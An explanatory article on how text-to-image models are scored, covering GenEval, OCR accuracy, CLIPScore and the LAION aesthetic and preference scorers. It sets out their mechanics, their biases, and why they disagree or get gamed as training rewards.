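# Evaluating text-to-image models when the metrics disagree: GenEval, OCR accuracy, CLIPScore and learned aesthetic and preference scores

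## Text-to-image models and the scores used to judge them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-Image models are well-known examples. People judge the picture by whether it matches the prompt and whether it looks good. Hartwig, Engel and colleagues call these compositional quality and general quality in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, and they point out that a picture can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a photorealistic image may ignore the prompt, and an image with every object in its place may still look artificial.

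The obvious way to measure either quality is to ask people, but that takes a lot of effort, and *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a growing interest in automatic scores as a result. Researchers now use these scores to compare finished models, and developers use them as targets when training new ones. A score that works well for comparing models can still work badly as a training target.

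### How a model makes an image

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains the idea with a sugar cube dissolving in tea, a kind of process the model learns to reverse. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. The network receives the prompt at every step, which steers the result. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a fair score for a model has to average over many images.

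Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. It mixes an image x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line,

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

and trains the network to predict the direction of that line, x₁ − x₀. Generation then starts at the noise end (t = 1) and follows the predicted direction back to an image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe flow matching as the dominant choice in recent image models, because it gives good pictures in fewer steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns up in many experiments on scoring, is a flow model and takes 40 steps by default. A third type, the autoregressive model, predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words.

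Nearly all diffusion and flow models also rely on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for images of a given class and which works the same way for prompts. During training, the program sometimes blanks out the prompt, so one network learns to predict both with it and without it. During generation, the program combines the two predictions:

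guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction without prompt).

With w = 0 there is no guidance, and a larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Some papers, such as *CFG-Zero* (2025), instead use a scale on which 1 means no guidance. Guidance improves the look of images and their fit to the prompt but often reduces their variety, as Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*.

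Guidance greatly affects a model's scores. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on eight scores with and without guidance, and guidance raised all eight. The model's score on GenEval, which tests objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 0.24 to 0.63. When a guided model is compared with an unguided one, part of any difference in their scores may therefore come from the guidance setting.

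Guidance also raised an early form of a recurring worry in this subject, that a method can improve its scores without improving its images. An older method steered generation with a separate image classifier, and researchers then graded the images with metrics that also relied on classifiers. Ho and Salimans asked whether the older method improved the images or just fooled the classifiers. Their own method uses no classifier and got a similar trade-off between quality and variety, which is some evidence that the older method's gains were at least partly real.

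### Rule-based and model-based scores

Zheng and colleagues sort their eight scores into two families. The rule-based family contains GenEval and OCR (optical character recognition) accuracy. OCR software reads the text in an image, and the accuracy score measures how closely it matches the text specified in the prompt. In the model-based family, a neural network outputs the score directly. CLIPScore estimates how well the image matches the prompt. An aesthetic predictor estimates how much people would like the look of an image, without using the prompt. Preference scorers such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt.

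Only the last step of GenEval and OCR accuracy is rule-based. GenEval needs an object detector to find the giraffes before a rule can count them, and OCR accuracy needs a text reader. Both are neural networks, and both make mistakes. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that uses rules at every step. Its checker is ordinary Python code that separates the image's pixels into patches of colour, classifies each patch as a circle, square or triangle by its outline, and then tests counts and positions. It can only judge coloured shapes on plain backgrounds, so checking for giraffes still requires a neural network.

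VQA-based metrics (from "visual question answering") don't fit neatly into either of the two families. They use a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and outputs text, to answer questions about the image. The questions can be as explicit as a rule, but every answer comes from the network.

### Three mugs and a sign

Suppose a prompt asks for three red mugs beside a sign reading "OPEN", and a model returns two images. Both spell the sign correctly. The first has three red mugs, but the lighting is flat and it looks like clip art. The second is beautiful, with soft morning light and rising steam, but it has only two mugs.

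The flat image scores higher on a GenEval-style check because the detector finds three mugs in it and only two in the beautiful image. The check gives no credit for details such as steam. (Liu and colleagues do give partial credit when they train on counting, so two mugs out of three would earn two thirds.) The images tie on OCR accuracy, since both signs read "OPEN". The beautiful image gets the higher aesthetic score because the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt into account.

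Preference scorers take the prompt as input, but they would probably still pick the beautiful image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scorers can count by pairing one image with two captions, one right and one wrong, so that guessing gets 50%. On CVBench's counting questions, PickScore chose correctly 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 55.6% and HPSv2 56.2%. The same three did better on another counting test, CountBench, with 73.8%, 63.4% and 79.9%. A preference scorer might therefore penalize the missing mug, but it would be unwise to rely on it to do so.

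Su and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. When a person chooses between two images for one prompt, the images usually differ in style, flaws and correctness at once. A scorer can therefore predict most of those choices from looks alone, without learning to count.

CLIPScore's ranking of the two images is harder to predict. Both contain red mugs and a sign, and CLIP, the network behind the score, got 57.8% on the CVBench counting questions and 82.6% on CountBench. A VQA-based metric would tend to score the flat image higher if its network counts well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, got 70.5% and 85.9% on the same tests.

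Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on coloured shapes and then tested it on ordinary prompts. Given a prompt for a vase, the trained model produced a flat shape with no shading. Its GenEval score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, while its average aesthetic score fell from 5.517 to 5.483 and its HPSv2.1 score from 0.300 to 0.294. However, its score on ImageReward, another preference scorer, rose, and human annotators preferred its images to the original model's 71.6% of the time on 160 ordinary prompts, so the two scores that fell were a poor guide to what people preferred here.

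### Three senses of "disagree"

The mugs show disagreement over a single image. Two scores look at the same pair of pictures and pick different winners.

Scores can also rank models differently when averaged over many prompts. Disagreements over single images can cancel out in the averages, but they don't always. The table gives some of Zheng and colleagues' results for three models. Higher is better in every column.

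| Model | GenEval | OCR accuracy | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.280 | 0.287 | 5.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 5.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.274 | 0.295 | 5.71 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large beats FLUX.1-dev on both rule-based scores but loses to it on the aesthetic score. SDXL, the oldest of the three, rarely renders text correctly but has the second-highest aesthetic score. HPSv2.1 and GenEval rank the same model first, but CLIPScore ranks a different one first, so the disagreement doesn't fall neatly between rule-based and learned scores.

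Two differences in setup make such tables harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues ran the two Stable Diffusion models at a higher resolution than their standard setting and do not mark FLUX.1-dev the same way, so small gaps deserve little weight. They also computed GenEval and OCR accuracy on those tests' own prompts but the model-based scores on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, so a model could change rank between columns because it handles one kind of prompt better. Hartwig and colleagues advise reporting compositional and general quality separately as well as their average. This is sensible because an average alone would hide the change in rank.

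The last sense concerns whether training a model to raise one score raises or lowers another. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, on different scores in turn. Training it on an object detector's score lowered its preference and aesthetic scores. Training it on a preference scorer raised its aesthetic score but lowered its compositional correctness.

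A table of finished models is not reliable evidence for or against this kind of disagreement. Better guidance raises every score at once, and more data or a bigger network might too, so two scores can rank all the models in a table alike and still diverge once training optimizes only one of them.

### When the score becomes the target

A reward is a score that training tries to raise. In the usual set-up, a form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of images for one prompt, the scorer grades each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring images more likely. Reward overfitting, which most papers call reward hacking, is a rise in the reward without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring performance on the true objective to get worse.

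Researchers can't measure the true objective directly, so they look at scores that played no part in training. Such a score is called out-of-domain, held-out or unseen, while a score used in training is in-domain. The same score can be in-domain in one experiment and out-of-domain in another. Zheng and colleagues trained on five scores and kept the aesthetic score, among others, as an out-of-domain check. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) instead uses the aesthetic score as a target, adjusting the starting noise and leaving the model unchanged. When the aesthetic score was the only target and there was no safeguard, it kept rising while two out-of-domain scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, kept falling.

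A score can compare models well and still fail as a training target. A comparison only needs the score to be right on average over the images that models ordinarily make, so the scorer's weaknesses do no harm if no model's images happen to trigger them. Training pushes a model toward any images that score highly, including ones that no ordinary model would produce. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an image model trained to draw a given number of animals, with a vision-language model judging the results. The image model began writing the number into the picture, so that one image has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The same judge might have been fine for testing ordinary models, since they don't write the number of animals into their images.

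There is some simple mathematics behind this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes its name from the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and it models the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ.

Picking the highest value of the measure M means picking some mixture of a high goal value G and a high error ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so that huge errors are extremely rare, pushing M up does only mild damage. If huge errors are common enough (if ξ has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal are *negatively* correlated among the top values of M. The measure can therefore track the goal well over most of its range and still mislead at the top, where training pushes it. This mathematical model is very abstract and doesn't show how thick the tails are for any actual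 image scorer.

A score can also fail without making any errors. The GenEval-style check was right about the flat picture of three mugs, but it doesn't measure lighting. If the reward measures only counting, training will favor even a small gain in counting accuracy that makes the images much uglier.

The standard brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

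average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

where β sets the price of moving away. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with and without the penalty, and it reached 0.95 both times. But DeQA, an out-of-domain score for image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. The penalised run took longer. The penalty knows nothing about quality, though. It charges the same for a useful change as for a harmful one of equal size, so setting β means deciding how much improvement to give up for safety.

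## CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor, 2021–2022

CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor date from 2021 and 2022, and papers from 2026 still use them. Both depend on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. A picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should have vectors that point in similar directions.

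### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people write many different things next to a picture. They switched to the easier task of matching each caption to its image.

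Each training step uses a batch of N images with their N captions. That gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. For every pairing, the program computes the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the caption vector c. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then turns the cosines for image i into probabilities:

P(caption j | image i) = exp(s · cos(v_i, c_j)) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(v_i, c_k)).

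Training adjusts the networks to raise the probability of the real caption for each image, and of the real image for each caption. It also adjusts the scale s, up to a limit of 100. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

Under this formula, a real pair only needs a higher cosine than the wrong pairings, not one near 1. With s at 100, a lead of 0.02 makes one caption about seven times as probable as another. The formula also rewards only details that help tell the captions in a batch apart. If "a horse eating grass" is the only caption in the batch that mentions a horse and grass, the networks can match it correctly without encoding which one is doing the eating.

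### From grading captions to grading images

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted a better way to grade captions that a machine had written for existing images. Most metrics at the time compared the machine's caption with several human ones, which are expensive to collect and may use different words for the same thing. CLIPScore compares the caption with the image directly:

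CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. They never saw a negative cosine, so the cut-off at zero hardly matters in practice.

CLIPScore agreed with people better than the older metrics. On one set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2 (100 would be perfect agreement). SPICE and CIDEr, two standard metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones, got 44.9 and 43.9. Hessel and colleagues also tested captions with a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. To check that CLIP hadn't just memorised its training data, they used 250 personal photographs that had never been online, and the score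 matched the majority's choice between two captions in 86% of cases.

CLIPScore agreed with people 99.3% of the time when one human caption was right and the other wrong, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct, where guessing gets 50%. For news photographs it got 65%, against 93% for an older metric called METEOR, because news captions often contain facts that the picture doesn't show.

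The 2021 tests graded captions for existing images, whereas evaluating image generation means comparing several images for one prompt. The tests are therefore only indirect evidence that CLIPScore can rank generated images. The result for two correct captions suggests it may do this poorly, because good image models mostly differ in small ways.

In an early test on generated images, CLIP score disagreed with human judgment. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) steered a diffusion model with CLIP guidance, which adjusts the image at each step to increase its match with the prompt's vector. This raised the CLIP score more than classifier-free guidance did, but human evaluators preferred the images from classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for their match with the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, images that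 score well by exploiting quirks of the scoring network.

The metric caught on anyway, and in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which introduced Google's Imagen model, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) described it as a key automatic measure of how well images match their captions. They warned that CLIP is ineffective at counting, so they also asked people to judge the images. The paper introduced DrawBench, whose prompts cover colours, counts, positions, written text and deliberately odd requests.

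### Why printed CLIPScores differ in scale

Recent papers on image generation often leave out the factor of 2.5. *ReCAST* (2026), which trains image models by reinforcement learning, defines CLIPScore as the unscaled cosine similarity. It also uses ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP than the ViT-B/32 that Hessel and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues also report unscaled values, between 0.285 and 0.295 for untuned models with guidance. Captioning papers may still apply the factor, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) does.

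Rescaling a plain cosine of 0.29 by 2.5 gives about 0.73, so a reader who compares the two numbers directly would see a large gap where there is none. The conversion is only rough, because different versions of CLIP give different cosines for the same image and caption.

The useful range of the plain scale is also very narrow. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance scored 0.237 even though it fails most GenEval prompts, and guidance raised the score only to 0.285. Differences between good models therefore appear in the second or third decimal place.

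### Word order and attributes

CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, ignoring how the things it mentions relate. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this with more than 50,000 cases in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In two of the tests, CLIP had to choose between two captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 63% of the time on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and 62% of the time when the captions swapped attributes between two objects.

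Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to the training task. In standard tests, a model has to find the right caption for an image within a large collection, and CLIP is trained on roughly the same task. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in such tests, most models did only slightly worse. A model can evidently do well without using word order, so training does little to make it learn word order. When they trained CLIP further with rearranged captions as wrong answers, its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%, and on attributes from 62% to 71%.

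*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) locates the fault more exactly. In tests on pictures of simple coloured shapes, CLIP matched the picture to the right caption, rather than one with the colours swapped, 56% of the time. A linear classifier trained to read a given object's colour from the image vector alone was 96% accurate, and a similar classifier on the text vector was 100% accurate. Each vector therefore records which colour belongs to which object, but the cosine between them mostly loses this information. Applying a learned linear transformation to the text vectors before taking the cosine recovers some of it.

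CLIPScore uses the ordinary cosine without any such correction. If a prompt asks for a red mug beside a blue sign and the model produces a blue mug beside a red sign, the score may barely change. The survey of earlier research in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) adds negation to these problems with relations and colours, so a prompt for a street with no cars is also risky to grade with CLIPScore.

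### Counting

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 images that each show between two and ten of some object. The test takes an image's caption, tries every number from two to ten in it, and checks which version gets the highest cosine. CLIP picked the right number 31.67% of the time, where guessing among nine options gets about 11%. (The 82.6% that Su and colleagues report for CLIP on CountBench came from a choice between only two captions.)

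The paper suggests two causes. First, captions rarely give exact counts for large groups, since people write "a group of" or "many" instead. After filtering a collection of 400 million web images, the researchers found over 158,000 usable examples for "two" but only around 100 for "ten". Second, even when a caption gives the number, the nouns are usually enough to match the caption to its image. Further training on captions with deliberately wrong numbers raised CLIP's accuracy to 75.93%, with little change on most tests unrelated to counting.

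*CountCLIP* (2024) replicated that repair on a small scale and got an improvement with a training set about 640 times smaller. But the repair only helps people who use the repaired network. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested a range of CLIP models on specially constructed images and texts and concluded that they still handle quantity poorly.

The weakness can affect the image model as well as CLIPScore, because some image models use CLIP's text network to encode the prompt. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* trained two versions of Imagen, one with the ordinary CLIP text network and one with the repaired version. On DrawBench's counting prompts, the share of images with the right number of objects rose from 24% with the ordinary network to 40% with the repaired one. An image model and a CLIPScore that both use ordinary CLIP can therefore have the same weakness, and the score would do little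 to reveal the resulting mistakes.

### Words written in the picture

An image can also get a high cosine similarity because it contains the caption's words as written text. In an example from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, a search for "nine hearts" with ordinary CLIP returned a picture with eleven hearts and the numeral 9.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured the strength of this pull in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They examined about two billion captioned web images collected by LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. More than half of the images contained writing, and the captions often repeated it, as with book covers and posters. When the researchers used software to paint over words that appeared in both an image and its caption, the average cosine fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they instead painted over areas where other images had text, it was 0.334,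 so the painting itself doesn't explain the fall.

This fall of 0.037 is more than three times the whole gap between the guided models in Zheng and colleagues' table, although the two papers probably used different versions of CLIP. The effect may be smaller for ordinary generated images, because LAION had kept only pairs with a cosine above 0.28, which favoured images whose writing matched their captions. Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selected captions. The models trained on captions that repeated the writing in the images became good at spotting text but lost most of their general ability, which is good evidence that the captions cause the bias.

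Rewarding written words is correct when the prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN", but if the prompt asks only for three red mugs, an image model could raise its CLIPScore by writing "three red mugs" on the wall.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The LAION aesthetic predictor takes only the image's CLIP vector and estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the current version as a simple linear model on top of CLIP ViT-L/14. In symbols,

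aesthetic score = u · v + b,

where v is the image vector and training sets the fixed vector u and the number b. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the predictor can't detect a missing mug.

Schuhmann, who founded LAION, built the predictor to find attractive training images. He applied it to 2.37 billion web images with English captions and published subsets of images that scored above various thresholds. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion used them for training. 12 million scored 6 or more, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. LAION chose the cut-offs by looking at samples, and had judged for an earlier version that images scoring below 5 were of limited use for training image generators.

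The aesthetic predictor's scale nominally runs from 1 to 10, but only about one web image in 200 reaches 6, so a rise from 5.4 to 5.9 is large. Using the predictor to grade a model is circular if it also selected the model's training images, because a high score then partly shows that the model has learned to imitate those images.

### Whose taste the predictor encodes

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the LAION aesthetic predictor's training data and tested its scores on large image collections. The ratings used to train it came from three datasets, AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) and LAION-Logos.

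| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Source of images | Online photography contests | AI image generators | Web images collected by LAION |
| Raters | Users of the contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

Schuhmann gives a smaller figure for LAION-Logos, 15,000 images. By either count, most of the images are photographs from one English-language website, and most of the rest have a rating from a single person. The ratings also measure slightly different things, since contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, while the AI enthusiasts judged how much they liked an image on its own. Some other networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose the linear model because he preferred how it ranked LAION's images.

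Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman collections. This is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it first appears, because many of those collections consist of objects rather than pictures. Taylor and colleagues accept that the predictor's preference for flat, figurative art may partly explain their absence.

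Their test on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt avoids most of that problem. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more. Only one of Picasso's 762 did, and none of Dalí's 479. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures something closer to photorealism than to beauty. That seems slightly too narrow, since Impressionist works had a median score of 5.89 and Realist works 5.87. A preference for recognisable scenes would fit these results better.

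The median aesthetic score for Cubist works was 5.50, which is 0.37 below Realism. In Zheng and colleagues' results, FLUX.1-dev leads Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by only 0.21, so a difference in default style could produce a gap of that size. A model that follows a prompt for a Cubist portrait will probably score lower than one that produces a realistic face instead.

The audit also found that images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 cut-off, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This result depends on what the captions mention, so it can't isolate the effect of the person shown.

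In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made the skin in pictures lighter or darker and left the rest unchanged. On AI-generated faces, the predictor's scores rose as skin got darker. On 210 photographs of real faces, changing the skin in either direction tended to lower the score. Changing the lightness of the background had a similar effect, so Xu interprets the result as a penalty for altered images rather than a preference for a skin tone. The experiment provides little evidence about the caption results, but it shows that auditing only generated faces can give the wrong answer.

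### Two scores from one image vector

When researchers compute CLIPScore with ViT-L/14, as *ReCAST* does, it uses the same image vector as the aesthetic predictor. CLIPScore compares that vector with the prompt's vector, and the aesthetic predictor compares it with a fixed direction learned from ratings. If CLIP's image network gives two pictures nearly the same vector, they get nearly the same scores on both metrics, however different they look to a person. An odd picture that happens to get a favourable vector could score high on both. The problem extends to some preference scorers. Xu notes that PickScore and HPSv2 are also built on versions of CLIP, while ImageReward uses a different network, BLIP.

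The two scores can still disagree, as they do about SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, because they measure CLIP image embeddings along different directions. But a rise in both is weaker evidence of better images than a rise in two scores built on unrelated networks.

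## GenEval and OCR accuracy: scoring by explicit rules, 2023

CLIPScore gives one number for a whole picture, so a low score doesn't show whether the model drew too few giraffes or gave them the wrong colour. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced that single score with a series of explicit checks on what an object detector finds. When an image fails, the program reports the reason, such as three giraffes where the prompt specified four.

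### Six kinds of prompt

GenEval has 553 prompts, divided into six tasks.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the image must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | "a photo of a bench" | The object |
| Two object | 99 | "a photo of a bird and a skateboard" | Both objects |
| Counting | 80 | "a photo of four handbags" | Exactly that number |
| Colours | 94 | "a photo of a red bicycle" | The object in that colour |
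| Position | 100 | "a photo of a bench left of a bear" | Both objects, placed as stated |
| Attribute binding | 100 | "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign" | Both objects, each in its own colour |

A script generated GenEval's prompts by filling each task's template with random words. The objects are the 80 kinds labelled in MS COCO, a large collection of photographs, because most of the best object detectors were trained on it. The numbers run from two to four. The ten colours exclude grey because grey objects tend to look almost black or white. The script forms plurals by adding an "s", which can produce errors such as "three sheeps".

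Random filling also produces odd requests, such as purple broccoli. These are useful because a model can't satisfy them by reproducing a common photograph. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, for the real pictures that CLIP matched most closely to each prompt. The search scored 0.89 on single objects but 0.00 on attribute binding.

### From picture to pass or fail

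The detector is Mask2Former, a neural network trained on MS COCO. For each object it finds, it outputs a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, a box around the object, and a mask marking the object's pixels. GenEval keeps every object with a confidence above 0.3. At that threshold the detector tends to report too many objects when several of one kind appear together, so the counting task uses a threshold of 0.9.

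Only GenEval's counting task limits how many of each object an image may contain. If the prompt is "a photo of a book and a laptop", a picture of three books and two laptops passes.

For position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. Object B counts as right of object A if

x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B),

where x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is the box's width. If a bear is 200 pixels wide and a bench is 300, their centres must be more than 50 pixels apart horizontally. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because image models often draw two objects that overlap or merge, and people then don't see either one as being to the left. "Above" and "below" work the same way with heights. Each prompt names only one direction, so a bench that floats in the sky to the left of a bear still passes as "left of".

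To check colour, the program crops the image to the object's bounding box and uses the object's mask to turn the background grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle", one set for each of the ten colours, and the program picks the colour with the highest cosine similarity. CLIP is bad at telling which of two objects has which colour, but here each crop shows only one object.

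GenEval uses CLIP ViT-L/14 in two of its six tasks. The LAION aesthetic predictor and some versions of CLIPScore use the same model, so GenEval isn't fully independent of the model-based scores.

An image passes only if every element of the prompt is right. It gets 1 or 0, with nothing in between. The model makes four images per prompt, 2,212 in all. The program averages the results within each task and then averages the six task scores with equal weight. For IF-XL, an image model from the research group DeepFloyd, that gives

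(0.97 + 0.74 + 0.66 + 0.81 + 0.13 + 0.35) / 6 = 0.61.

### Scores in 2023 and later

The table shows results for three of the models Ghosh and colleagues tested, and the 2025 results Liu and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | IF-XL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Two object | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
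| Colours | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Attribute binding | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The comparison of SDXL and IF-XL is an early case of the metrics disagreeing. The two models nearly tied on CLIP, with average cosines (multiplied by 100) of 36.7 and 36.5. IF-XL scored 0.06 higher on GenEval, where changing the starting noise shifts scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. Most of that lead comes from counting, which CLIP is known to be weak at, so GenEval is more believable here. But Ghosh and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for SDXL, so they couldn't check this directly.

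The separate checks also reveal patterns of error that an average would hide. When IF-XL drew both objects in a position prompt, it tended to put the first one on the left, whatever position the prompt specified. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more likely than IF-XL to swap the colours of two objects. Larger versions of IF did better on counting and attribute binding but not consistently on position, which suggests that a bigger image network alone wouldn't fix position errors.

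### How well GenEval agreed with people

To check the rules against human judgment, Ghosh and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotate 1,200 images, 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and the web search. For each image, five workers counted the objects, named their colours, gave their relative position, rated how realistic they looked, and scored how well the image matched the prompt.

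GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time and CLIPScore 80%, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore doesn't output a pass or fail, so Ghosh and colleagues chose the cut-off that best matched the annotators in each task, which gave CLIPScore some advantage. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time and CLIPScore 87%.

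The lead of three or four points is modest, but its size varies a lot by task. The table gives the percentage agreement with annotators for GenEval and two versions of CLIPScore.

| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore (ViT-H/14) | CLIPScore (ViT-B/32) | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Two object | 79.9 | 82.8 | 72.0 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 82.3 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 90.1 |
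| Colours | 80.8 | 82.7 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 68.2 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Attribute binding | 79.9 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 85.3 |
| Overall | 83.4 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 87.8 |

Ghosh and colleagues highlight GenEval's 22-point lead on counting over ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP in the original CLIPScore. The 80% overall figure is for the newer ViT-H/14, and GenEval's counting lead over that version is only 9 points. ViT-H/14 also beats GenEval on two-object prompts. GenEval's advantage over both versions is in counting, position and attribute binding, the tasks that depend on how many objects there are or which one is which.

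Percentages like these flatter any checker on an easy task. Nearly every single-object image was correct, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with people almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GenEval's kappa on single objects was about 0, because p_e was so close to 1 that a few disagreements cancelled out everything else. The 95.3% in the table is therefore almost no evidence that the check works on that task.

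GenEval's kappa also depends heavily on its settings. On the counting task, raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. On attribute binding, the colour check had a kappa of 0.01 when CLIP processed the whole image and 0.49 when it processed only the cut-out object. Ghosh and colleagues chose some of these settings using the same annotations they used to grade GenEval, which could have inflated the results. To test this, they repeatedly picked the counting threshold and the position margin on part of the annotations and checked them on the rest. Agreement stayed at about 82% for both, so the inflation was probably small.

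GenEval was stricter than human annotators, who accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 72% of IF-XL's. The models' GenEval scores were 0.50 and 0.61. The human figures come from a sample of 100 prompts, so the gaps are approximate, but IF-XL scored higher on both measures. The study covered only the image models available at the time, and GenEval's agreement with human judgments fell as newer models replaced them.

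### Where the detector and the colour check fail

Ghosh and colleagues identify three kinds of image that can cause scoring errors. When an object has holes, its mask may include them, so the wall behind a chair can affect the colour GenEval assigns to the chair. When objects of the same kind overlap, the detector may merge two of them into one box and count too few. The detector was trained on photographs, so it recognises objects less reliably in clip art and other simple drawings.

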